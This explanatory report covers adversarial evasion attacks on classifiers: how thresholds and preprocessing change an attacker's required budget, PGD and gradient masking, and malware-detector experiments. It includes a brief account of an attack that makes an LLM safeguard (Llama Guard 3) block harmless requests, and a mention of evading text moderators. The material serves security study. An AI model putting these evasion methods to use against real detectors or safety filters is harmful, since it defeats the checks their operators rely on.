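# How Decision Thresholds and Input Preprocessing Affect Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks

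## What happens between an input and a decision?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or photographs of cats and dogs. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input so that the program sorts it wrongly. The change is often slight, such as a few reworded phrases or a shift in pixel values that no person would notice. Researchers fooled simple spam filters this way in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to generate such changes for neural networks and simpler models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces this history in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

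Much of the research concerns the model alone, but in use, software first prepares the input by resizing, rounding or cleaning it, and a cut-off then turns the model's output into a decision. Engineers may choose the preparation and the cut-off for practical reasons, such as the image size a network requires or the number of false alarms staff can handle. These choices also affect what an attacker has to do to cause a wrong decision.

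### From photograph to decision

The whole path from raw input to decision is the pipeline, and one line describes it:

flag x if g(t(x)) ≥ τ

Here x is the raw input, t is the preprocessing, g is the model's score and τ is the decision threshold. This notation combines two common ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, threshold a continuous score g at zero and label inputs with positive scores as malicious. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write the pipeline as f ∘ t, where f labels the preprocessed image.

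Suppose a user uploads a photograph of 1024×1024 pixels to a website that screens for prohibited content. Many networks accept only one input size; *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives ResNet and VGG19, two standard image classifiers, as examples that need 224×224 pixels. The preprocessing shrinks the photograph from 1,048,576 pixels to 50,176. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps one pixel from each block and drops the rest, so more than 95% of the pixels never reach the model. Image-scaling attacks exploit this loss. The software then normalises the colour values, which the file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. It turns each value into a fraction between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The model then returns a score, say 0.83. The website flags the photograph if the threshold τ is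 0.80 but publishes it if τ is 0.90.

Resizing discards information, so many different photographs become the same model input. Normalisation changes the units without losing information, but the stated size of an attack depends on which units are used. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 0.01 in a pixel becomes a change of 0.04 in the model's input.

The attacker's point of access along this path also matters. In its ImageNet experiments, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) resizes and crops each image, applies the attack, clips the result to the range 0 to 1, and then normalises it. This attacker edits an image that the system has already resized, which a user who uploads a photograph cannot do. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes attackers who can access the output of the preprocessing from those who can access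 only its input, and treats the second case as more realistic. From here on, the attacker changes the raw input x unless stated otherwise.

### Thresholds and two kinds of error

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In an invented example, an operator runs a malware detector on 100 malicious files and 1,000 harmless ones, and counts the files flagged at four settings of the threshold τ.

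| Threshold τ | Malicious files flagged (of 100) | Harmless files flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 200 | 98% | 20% |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of malicious files that the pipeline flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Each row of the table is an operating point. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where τ is so high that the pipeline flags nothing, to (1, 1), where the pipeline flags everything. Changing τ moves the operating point along the curve, but only a different model or different preprocessing can produce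 a different curve.

A service that scans a million harmless files a day would raise 10,000 false alarms at a false positive rate of 1%, and 2,000 at 0.2%. Operators of large systems therefore have reason to work near the left edge of the ROC curve, where the detection rate is also lowest. An ordinary ROC curve describes performance on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who reduces the scores of malicious files lowers the detection rate, while the false positive rate stays the same because the harmless files have not changed.

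Many classifiers appear to have no threshold, because they simply pick the class with the highest score. They do have one. If a network gives "cat" 4.1, "dog" 3.8 and "fox" 0.2, the margin of "cat" over its nearest rival is 0.3, and "cat" wins because that margin is above zero. In general the pipeline assigns class y when

m(x) = (score of y) − (highest score of any other class) ≥ 0

so m plays the part of g, and τ is 0. Sitawarin and colleagues use the same quantity with its sign reversed as the number that an attacker tries to push above zero. An operator can also demand a larger margin. With two classes, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities makes a probability of 0.5 equal to a margin of zero and a probability of 0.9 equal to a margin of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). Insisting on 90% confidence before assigning a class is thus a threshold of 2.2 on the margin.

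### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that lies close to an original x and leads the pipeline to a wrong decision. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) includes preprocessing in its definition, which requires that the altered image stay within a distance ε of the original and that the model give the two images different labels after preprocessing. Definitions usually start from an input that the classifier gets right, because changing a wrong label might correct it.

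NIST uses "evasion" for every attack of this kind on a deployed model. Here it has a narrower meaning suited to detectors. The original input x should be flagged, with g(t(x)) ≥ τ, and the attacker finds an x′ with g(t(x′)) < τ.

The distance ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe the usual choices. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, suppose image A has three grey pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), and an attacker changes them to (0.23, 0.50, 0.86). The changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04, so the attack has an ℓ∞ size of 0.04 and an ℓ2 size of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Shifting all three pixels by 0.04 leaves the ℓ∞ size at 0.04 but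 raises the ℓ2 size to 0.069. The gap widens with the number of values. In a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, shifting each by 0.04 gives an ℓ2 size of about 15.5.

These norms are convenient, but they fit human perception badly. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that moving a photograph one pixel sideways is invisible but produces a large ℓ2 distance. For text, a limit on the number of changed words makes more sense. Real attackers may ignore such limits. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

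Attackers also differ in what they know. Mucsányi and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. NIST's definition requires full knowledge of the machine-learning system and includes adaptive attacks, which are designed around the specific defence. An attacker who knows every weight but doesn't know that the system rounds its inputs during preprocessing is therefore white-box under the first definition but not under NIST's. This report uses NIST's definition. At the other extreme, the attacker in a hard-label attack can only submit inputs and read the final decisions, without scores.

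Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the pipeline still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. It depends on the attack as much as on the pipeline. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They reported more than 64% accuracy against weaker attacks that had no direct access to the network and 46% against their strongest white-box attack. Each figure is an upper bound, because a better search may find adversarial examples that the earlier one missed.

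### How an attacker searches

In most white-box attacks, the attacker treats the search as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the pipeline's output gets worse for the defender. For evasion, L can be the negative of the score. The gradient of L with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this gradient once, moving every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises L.

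Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value, and the attacker also clips the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. This projection is for an ℓ∞ budget; an ℓ2 budget needs a different one.

In this example, preprocessing leaves Image A unchanged, the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and the threshold τ is 0.22. The image scores 0.35, so the pipeline flags it. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 and a step size of 0.03, and lowers the score by decreasing the first and third pixels and increasing the second. The first step gives (0.17, 0.53, 0.87), which scores 0.245 and is still flagged. The second gives (0.14, 0.56, 0.84), but every pixel is now 0.06 from its original value, which exceeds the budget,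 so the projection moves the image back to (0.16, 0.54, 0.86). That image scores 0.21 and passes.

A single FGSM step of 0.04 would have reached the same point, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes with the input, so a direction that helps the attack at first may soon stop helping. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates worst-case vulnerability and presents PGD as a response to this. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

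PGD can still fail to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. To see how often it gets stuck, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. Their experiments used networks with usable gradients, and preprocessing can make gradients unusable.

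Without access to the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries. If the system returns scores, the attacker can change each input value slightly in turn and record how the score changes. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this takes 120,001 queries for a single gradient of a 200×200 colour image. A hard-label attacker, who sees only the decision, can start from an image near the point where the decision flips, add small random changes, note which side each one lands on, and average their directions, giving opposite signs to changes that land on opposite sides. Other methods need fewer queries, and according to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000.

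### Removing, moving and hiding adversarial examples

A new threshold or preprocessing step can remove the adversarial examples within a budget, so that no permitted change causes a wrong decision. It can also move them, so that old attacks fail but different changes, or changes to different inputs, succeed. Or it can hide them from one kind of search, which protects the model only until the adversary searches differently. Mądry and colleagues combine the first and third outcomes when they describe the aim of training as a model with no adversarial examples, or at least one where "an adversary cannot find them easily".

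Rounding three-pixel images illustrates all of this. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, far more coarsely than real image formats do, while the score, the threshold of 0.22 and the budget of 0.04 stay the same. Every permitted change to image A now rounds back to (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), which scores 0.35, so image A no longer has any adversarial examples.

Rounding protected image A, but it makes image B, (0.26, 0.54, 0.86), vulnerable. Without rounding, image B scores 0.41, and the best attack within the budget lowers the score only to 0.27, so the attack fails. With rounding, the image becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.9), and changing each pixel by just 0.02, to (0.24, 0.56, 0.84), moves all three across a rounding boundary. The model then receives (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.20, and the image passes.

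PGD would not reveal the difference. A rounded value stays constant under tiny changes, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and PGD never moves from either starting image. This is called gradient masking. A tester who relied on PGD would declare both images safe, but only image A is. Starting from random points within the budget would expose image B's vulnerability in about one run in twenty, but that chance falls quickly as the number of pixels grows.

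Thresholds need the same scrutiny. Without the rounding step, lowering τ from 0.22 to 0.20 protects image A against any search within the budget, because no permitted change takes its score below 0.21. But if the budget rises to 0.05, the attacker can lower the score to 0.175 and evade again. Biggio and colleagues warn that slightly adjusting the threshold easily thwarts an attack that only just crosses it, so their attacker pushes the score as low as the budget permits.

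## How does moving the decision threshold change what an attacker must do?

Lowering τ from 0.22 to 0.20 protected image A against a budget of 0.04 but not 0.05. When the score is linear, a formula gives the exact budget at which evasion becomes possible.

### The price of a lower threshold

A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose preprocessing leaves the input alone and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging attack lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes reduces the score by ε times the absolute size of the weight. Together they reduce it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The pipeline flags x when g(x) ≥ τ, so evasion requires

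ε > (g(x) − τ) / ‖w‖₁

Image A had a score of 0.35, and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, so ‖w‖₁ is 3.5. At τ = 0.22, the attacker needs a budget above 0.13/3.5, or about 0.037. At τ = 0.20, the budget must exceed 0.15/3.5, or about 0.043. A budget of 0.04 is therefore enough at τ = 0.22 but not at τ = 0.20.

Lowering the threshold by Δ therefore raises the attacker's required budget by Δ/‖w‖₁ for every input. This increase is very small when inputs have many features. For example, images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.05, ‖w‖₁ is 39.2, and lowering the threshold by 1 means the attacker must change each pixel by only about 0.026 more, or six to seven grey levels out of 255.

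Whether a threshold shift of 1 is large depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling w, b and τ together doubles every score without changing any decisions. The size of a shift in a probability threshold can also mislead. With the usual two-class conversion from scores to probabilities, lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% lowers it by 2.2 on the underlying score, so the attacker in this example must change each pixel by an additional 0.056. Lowering it from 10% to 1% looks like a smaller step but requires a slightly larger additional change, 0.061.

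The derivation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. The paper's test used a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. With the example's weights of 0.05, an attack of that size would shift the score by 9.8. To cancel that shift without any other defense, an operator would have to lower the threshold from a probability of 50% to about 0.006%.

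Training can instead change the denominator, ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the worst-case input by building the term ε‖w‖₁ into the loss, which penalises large weights until the model classifies its examples with a comfortable margin. Reducing ‖w‖₁ while keeping the two classes' scores as far apart as before makes both kinds of error harder to cause, which moving the threshold can't do.

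The formula slightly overstates the attacker's power over images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker cannot darken a black pixel, for example. If these limits block half of the desired changes in the 784-pixel example, the usable part of ‖w‖₁ falls to 19.6, and a threshold shift of 1 adds 0.051 to the change required per pixel. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives fast algorithms for finding the smallest input change that alters a linear classifier's decision under these limits.

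For an ℓ2 budget, the square root of the sum of the squared weights replaces ‖w‖₁. If the budget limits the sum of all the changes, only the largest weight matters, because the attacker does best to change only that feature. Biggio and colleagues saw this in a malicious-PDF detector that counted keywords, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Against a linear model, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection at a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.5%.

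### When the score is not linear

The slope of a neural network's score varies across the input space, so the effect of a threshold shift on the attacker varies too. Suppose a score stays near 0.9 until the attacker has changed each pixel by 0.020, then falls to 0.1 by 0.022. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.2 adds less than 0.002 to the change the attacker must make to each pixel. The same shift could add far more around another image, where the score falls gradually.

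Hein and Andriushchenko proved a lower bound that covers such models, provided the score is smooth. Their theorem compares the scores of competing classes, and it applies to a threshold when the constant τ replaces the competing class's score. Choose a distance R, and let G be the largest size of the gradient anywhere within R of the input. For an ℓ∞ budget, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Then no change smaller than both R and (g(x) − τ)/G can cause evasion. For a linear score, G equals ‖w‖₁ everywhere and the bound is exact. For other models, the attacker may need a much larger change than the bound, so a lower threshold raises the guaranteed minimum but may not necessarily raise the change actually needed by the same amount.

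The largest slope over the whole input space, known as the Lipschitz constant, can replace G. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents this as a general robustness guarantee based on the margin between classes. The same constant works for every input, but a single steep region weakens the guarantee for all of them. On networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained guarantees up to eight times larger from local slopes than from global ones.

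Applying the linear formula with the gradient at the original input is an unreliable way to work out how much a given threshold shift changes the perturbation an attacker needs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this gradient to produce good attacks, and their one-step method fooled a network on 89.4% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.25. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks exactly along straight lines and found more changes of slope in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. This finding is compatible with the attack's success because a count of slope changes doesn't measure how large they are.

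### Detection and false alarms under attack

How many more harmless inputs are flagged when the operator lowers the threshold depends on how their scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of malicious inputs are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also that an attack lowers every malicious score by 1.

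| Threshold τ | False positive rate | Detection without attack | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | 69% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 37% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 14% |

The same attack removes about a quarter of the detections at τ = 1.5, half at 2.33 and 70% at 3.09. Operators who set a high threshold to limit false alarms therefore lose the largest share of their detections. Summary statistics can hide this loss. For example, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random harmless one, falls only from 0.98 to 0.92.

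An operator can restore the original detection rate by lowering the threshold by 1, the size of the attack. Starting from τ = 2.33, this brings detection back to 75% but raises the false positive rate from 1% to 9.2%. A service that scans a million harmless files a day would then have 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Biggio and colleagues wrote that better security probably has to be balanced against more false positives.

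If the two classes are equally common and the operator wants the fewest errors, the best threshold is where the two distributions cross. Without an attack, that is 1.5, halfway between the means. The attack moves the malicious mean to 2, so the crossing point moves to 1.0. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 reduces the error rate under attack from 18.8% to 15.9%, but increases the error rate without an attack from 6.7% to 9.1%. A threshold of 1.0 therefore produces fewer errors than 1.5 only if attackers alter more than about 45% of malicious inputs.

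### Why attackers aim past the boundary

So far, we have assumed that the attacker uses the full budget. If the attacker instead stops as soon as the score drops below τ, lowering the threshold slightly can defeat the attack, as Biggio and colleagues warn.

In the normal-distribution example, suppose the attacker can still reduce a score by at most 1 but stops just below τ = 2.33 whenever possible. Detection is still 37%. The operator then lowers the threshold to 2.28, which raises the false positive rate only from 1% to 1.1%. Detection jumps to 76% because all the altered inputs that were just below 2.33 are now above the threshold. If the attacker had used the full reduction on every input, the same adjustment would have raised detection only from 37% to 39%.

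The rise in detection to 76% would not last, because an attacker who learned the new threshold could aim just below 2.28 and bring detection back to 39%. A tester who changes the threshold and then replays old attacks that had barely succeeded could easily mistake the temporary gain for robustness.

Biggio and colleagues illustrated their attack by turning a handwritten 3 into an image that a linear classifier labelled a 7. Each step changed the total grey level by 10. They showed the first image that crossed the boundary, but let the attack run for 500 steps in total, which used the full budget of 5,000.

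A safety margin also helps an attacker who doesn't know the exact model and trains a substitute to attack instead, because the substitute's scores will differ somewhat from the real ones. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 samples, labelled by the target classifier, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that maximum-confidence attacks are better suited to security evaluation than minimal-perturbation attacks and transfer better between models.

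An attacker who follows the gradient to push the score down may end up far from the training data, where the model's scores mean little, or get stuck on a flat stretch before reaching the boundary. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulls the altered input towards known harmless examples. This slowed the attack on linear models, because the path was less direct, but it helped against neural networks, where the plain search often failed to start. In the digit example, the plain attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7, while the modified one produced something like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

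### Pushing harmless inputs over the threshold

Some attackers want the pipeline to flag inputs that it should let through. For example, a competitor might try to get a shop's emails marked as spam. Biggio and Roli distinguish integrity violations, in which an attacker evades detection without disturbing normal operation, from availability violations, which deprive legitimate users of the service.

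For a harmless input with a score below τ, the linear derivation works in reverse. The attacker has to raise the score, which requires

ε ≥ (τ − g(x)) / ‖w‖₁

In the 784-pixel example, if the threshold drops by 1, an attacker who wants a harmless image flagged can change each pixel by 0.026 less, while the evader must change each pixel by 0.026 more. If a malicious image scores 3 and a harmless image scores 0, the per-pixel changes the two attackers need add up to 3/39.2, or 0.077, for any threshold τ between those scores, so moving the threshold makes one image harder to attack and the other easier. At τ = 1.5, each attacker needs about 0.038. At τ = 1.0, the evader needs 0.051 and the other attacker needs 0.026.

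In the normal-distribution example, an attack that raises harmless scores by 1 increases the false positive rate at τ = 1.5 from 6.7% to 31%. At τ = 1.0, the best setting against evasion with equal classes, the same attack increases the rate from 16% to 50%.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) demonstrates an attack of this kind on models that screen requests to chatbots. The attacker inserts a short piece of text into the template that a user's software adds to each request. To do this, the attacker needs a way to alter the template, for instance by compromising the software. In the most favourable setting, where the attacker had full access to the screening model, the insertion caused Llama Guard 3 to block more than 97% of harmless requests. The paper treats the screening model as a yes-or-no classifier, so its results don't show how much a different threshold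 would help.

Attackers can also use false alarms to make later evasion easier. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) studies text classifiers protected by a separate detector of adversarial attacks. The attacker alters hateful posts so that the classifier still labels them correctly but the detector raises an alarm. Moderators check the posts, find nothing wrong with the classifier's decisions and gradually lose trust in the detector. The company might then abandon it. Raising the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms also makes later attacks easier to hide.

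### Robustness at the expense of the rare class

When attackers can push inputs in both directions, the best threshold depends heavily on how common each class is. Keep the normal distributions with means 0 and 3, but suppose there are ten harmless inputs for every malicious one. The threshold with the fewest errors is now

τ = (midpoint of the two means) + ln(10) / (distance between the means)

Without an attack this gives 1.5 + 2.30/3, or 2.27. If attackers raise every harmless score by 1 and lower every malicious score by 1, the means become 1 and 2. The midpoint is still 1.5, but the distance has shrunk to 1, so the best threshold rises to 3.80. The direction of the change depends on who attacks:

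| Inputs under attack | Best τ, equal classes | Best τ, ten harmless per malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.27 |
| Malicious only | 1.0 | 2.15 |
| Harmless only | 2.0 | 3.15 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.80 |

At τ = 2.27, attacks on both classes produce an error rate of 14.8%, mostly because harmless inputs are numerous and 10% of them cross the threshold. Raising τ to the robust threshold of 3.80 reduces the error rate to 9.0%, but the share of malicious inputs detected falls from 39% to under 4% under attack, and from 77% to 21% without an attack. A pipeline that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 9.1%, so nearly all of the robust threshold's improvement comes from flagging very few inputs, including malicious ones.

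Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that this is a general feature of two normally distributed classes with equal spread and an ℓ2 budget. They count an input as an error if any change within the budget would make the classifier wrong. In their notation the class means are μ and −μ, and the optimal robust classifier behaves like the ordinary optimal classifier with the logarithm of the class ratio multiplied by

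1 / (1 − ε/‖μ‖)

In the example, ‖μ‖ is 1.5, half the distance between the means, and ε is 1, so the multiplier is 3. Since 3 × ln(10) = ln(1000), the optimal robust classifier treats a ratio of ten to one as if it were a thousand to one. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable, so no useful classifier remains.

When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero, so multiplying it changes nothing and the same threshold is best with and without an attack. When one class is more common, no classifier can minimise both the error rate under attack and the error rate without one. The larger class has more inputs near the boundary for an attacker to push across, so the best boundary under attack is further into the smaller class.

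A more complicated model wouldn't help in this setting. An attack turns every input within ε of a region of wrong decisions into a potential error. Among all regions that contain a given share of a normal distribution, one with a flat edge gains the least probability when it expands by ε. From this, Dobriban and colleagues show that for any classifier, including a deep network, there is a linear one that does at least as well both with and without an attack. These linear classifiers can all use the same weights and differ only in their thresholds, so in this model the choice of τ determines the tradeoff between ordinary and robust accuracy. Real data are rarely so regular, and better weights might still improve a network trained on them.

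With three classes, the best robust classifier may never predict one of them. Suppose the middle class occupies a band of scores between two thresholds. If the band is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push any input out of it, so no middle-class input is reliably classified correctly under attack, and the band only takes scores away from the other two classes. Dobriban and colleagues show that removing such a band always improves robustness. A tiny change in the class proportions can therefore make the best thresholds jump from a single shared value to two values more than 2ε apart.

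Class imbalance also changes how much accuracy a robust classifier loses on unaltered inputs. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied ℓ∞ budgets and allowed input values to vary together. An ordinary optimal classifier makes the most errors when the classes are equally common, because it has no larger class to favour. They proved that a robust classifier can instead make more errors on unaltered inputs when the classes become slightly unequal. The normal-distribution example satisfies the condition for this result. With the robust threshold, the error rate on unaltered inputs is 6.7% for equal classes, 9.2% at four to one and 7.2% at ten to one. With the ordinary threshold, it is 3.2% at ten to one.

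They also found that an ℓ∞ attacker can create a trade-off even with equal classes, because the attack may change the best weights as well as the best threshold. For a small attack budget ε, the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy grows at most with ε².

All of these thresholds minimise the number of errors, so a missed attack counts the same as a false alarm. Few operators of malware detectors would weight the two equally. If one missed malicious file is as bad as ten false alarms, that weighting exactly cancels the ten-to-one class ratio, and the best threshold in the example is 1.5 both without an attack and with attacks on both classes.

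## What do experiments show when the threshold is changed under attack?

In the normal-distribution example, the same attack removed a quarter of the detections at a low threshold and 70% at a high one. Experiments on real detectors usually report this loss as the attack success rate, the share of initially flagged inputs that pass after the attack. Some researchers change the threshold directly. Others choose a false positive rate, find the threshold that produces it on harmless inputs, and attack the detector at that threshold.

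### Early tests on malware detectors

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files, PDFRATE and Hidost. Their attacker saw only whether a detector accepted or rejected each file. At the default thresholds, the attack evaded both detectors with all 500 malicious files. The researchers then lowered the thresholds and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. Against PDFRATE, whose default threshold is 0.5, the attack still succeeded with every file at 0.45, but its success rate fell to 68% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35.

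This protection may have reduced accuracy very little. PDFRATE's developers had reported that any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave almost the same accuracy, because most unaltered files score very close to 0 or 1. Altered files, however, end up just below the threshold if the attacker stops at the first success. The results also depend on the query limit, since Dang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the file had not evaded detection within 2,500 queries, and some of those files might have done so within 10,000.

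Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, instead fixed the false positive rate at 0.1% for six detectors of Windows malware. The thresholds that produced this rate ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, so a threshold's value is a poor guide to how strict a detector is. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, had a threshold of 0.99 and detected 92% of the malware in a standard test set. The attackers then used full access to the network to alter 104 malicious programs. Changing 58 bytes per program cut detection to 23%, and the most effective attack cut it to 7%.

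A detector built from decision trees, with a threshold of 0.49, still caught at least 94% of the programs altered to fool the other models. It uses many features besides raw bytes. But a different attack, which added material from harmless programs, worked against it too. At the same false positive rate, the outcome depended heavily on which attack was used against which model.

### Malware detectors in 2026

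Both the malware and the attacks have changed since those experiments. *PhantomCall* (2026) tested three detectors, MalConv, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, on Windows malware submitted to a public archive in 2025. The last two are neural networks that analyse how a program's functions call one another. The table compares the paper's attack with an earlier one, MalGuise, at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%.

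| Detector | Attack | Success at 0.1% | Success at 1% | Evading files per hour at 0.1% | Evading files per hour at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | PhantomCall | 100% | 98.3% | 1,234 | 245 |
| MalGraph | MalGuise | 91.1% | 82.2% | 22 | 14 |
| MalGraph | PhantomCall | 96.8% | 96.9% | 36 | 26 |
| SAFE+GNN | PhantomCall | 97.4% | 85.0% | 42 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold, which means accepting more false alarms, slowed every attack in the table and made most of them fail more often, but it would not stop a patient attacker. Against SAFE+GNN, the attacker also had to add more material to each program, and the median increase in file size among successful attacks rose from 5.0% to 16.5%.

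The success rates leave out malware that the higher threshold never flagged. From the same collection of files, MalConv flagged 3,662 malicious programs at a false positive rate of 1% but only 559 at 0.1%, so the higher threshold lost 3,103 detections before any attack. After the attack, 62 detections remained at 1% and none at 0.1%. Against MalGraph, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time at both thresholds, but the lower threshold left slightly more programs detected afterward, 99 compared with 83.

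A high initial score offered little protection. Among programs that the detectors had scored at 0.999 or more, at least 81% still evaded detection at every setting. Under the usual logistic conversion, a probability of 0.999 corresponds to an underlying score 6.9 above the 50% point, but whether that is a large margin depends on how far an attack can move the score.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that turns programs into images and retrains each month on recent files. They used PGD to change each pixel by at most 2/255, without requiring that the altered image correspond to a working program. They tested thresholds that gave false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The attack always succeeded against the ordinary detector, even at the lowest threshold. Against the least robust of the versions trained to resist PGD,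 its success rate fell from 40% to 27% to 18% as the threshold was lowered.

The files under attack also changed with the threshold. To compare models fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had flagged. Over five months of tests, this left 623 programs at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 2,152 at 2%. The additional programs had scored too low for at least one version to flag them at 0.5%, so they were probably easier to push below the threshold. If so, the fall from 40% to 18% understates how much the lower threshold protected the original 623.

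With a budget four times as large (8/255), PGD evaded this hardened version every time, so the benefit disappeared. An operator who had tested only the smaller budget could have wrongly concluded that the threshold gave general protection.

Text moderation is also vulnerable to strong attacks. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) needed only three queries to the detector to keep detection rates below 1% across the systems they tested.

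### Thresholds that switch on a defence

Some image classifiers use a second threshold to decide whether to correct an input before classifying it. If the threshold is too low, the system corrects clean images needlessly, which wastes computation and may damage them. If it is too high, adversarial examples reach the classifier uncorrected.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measured this trade-off for a model that matches images with text, averaging over 12 datasets. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 increased accuracy on unaltered images from 63.3% to 66.3%, but reduced robust accuracy against PGD with a budget of 1/255 from 60.6% to 53.3%. Images altered this weakly score only slightly higher than unaltered ones, so a strict threshold misses many of them. *ReACT-CLIP* uses a threshold of 0.7, which kept much of the gain on unaltered images and avoided the largest losses in robust accuracy.

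Robust accuracy can also change abruptly. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tested a defence that measures how much a batch of images differs statistically from clean ones, and cleans the batch if the difference exceeds a threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust accuracy was 53.75% at every tested threshold from 0.010 to 0.025, but dropped to 0.46% at 0.030. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 78.61%, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the failure. The attacked batches probably measured just below 0.030, so the defence no longer cleaned them.

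On CIFAR10, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 1.00 hardly affected the same defence. Its ℓ∞ robust accuracy against PGD was 66.98% at thresholds up to 0.70 and 64.75% at 1.00. A threshold that looks safe on one dataset may therefore be far past the point where robust accuracy drops sharply on another.

### Matching faces and voices

A verification system compares a new photograph or recording with a stored one and accepts the claimed identity if their similarity score reaches the threshold τ. An impostor must reach τ to be accepted, so raising it makes the attack harder. A higher threshold also causes the system to reject more honest users, whose recordings vary with background noise, illness and the microphone used.

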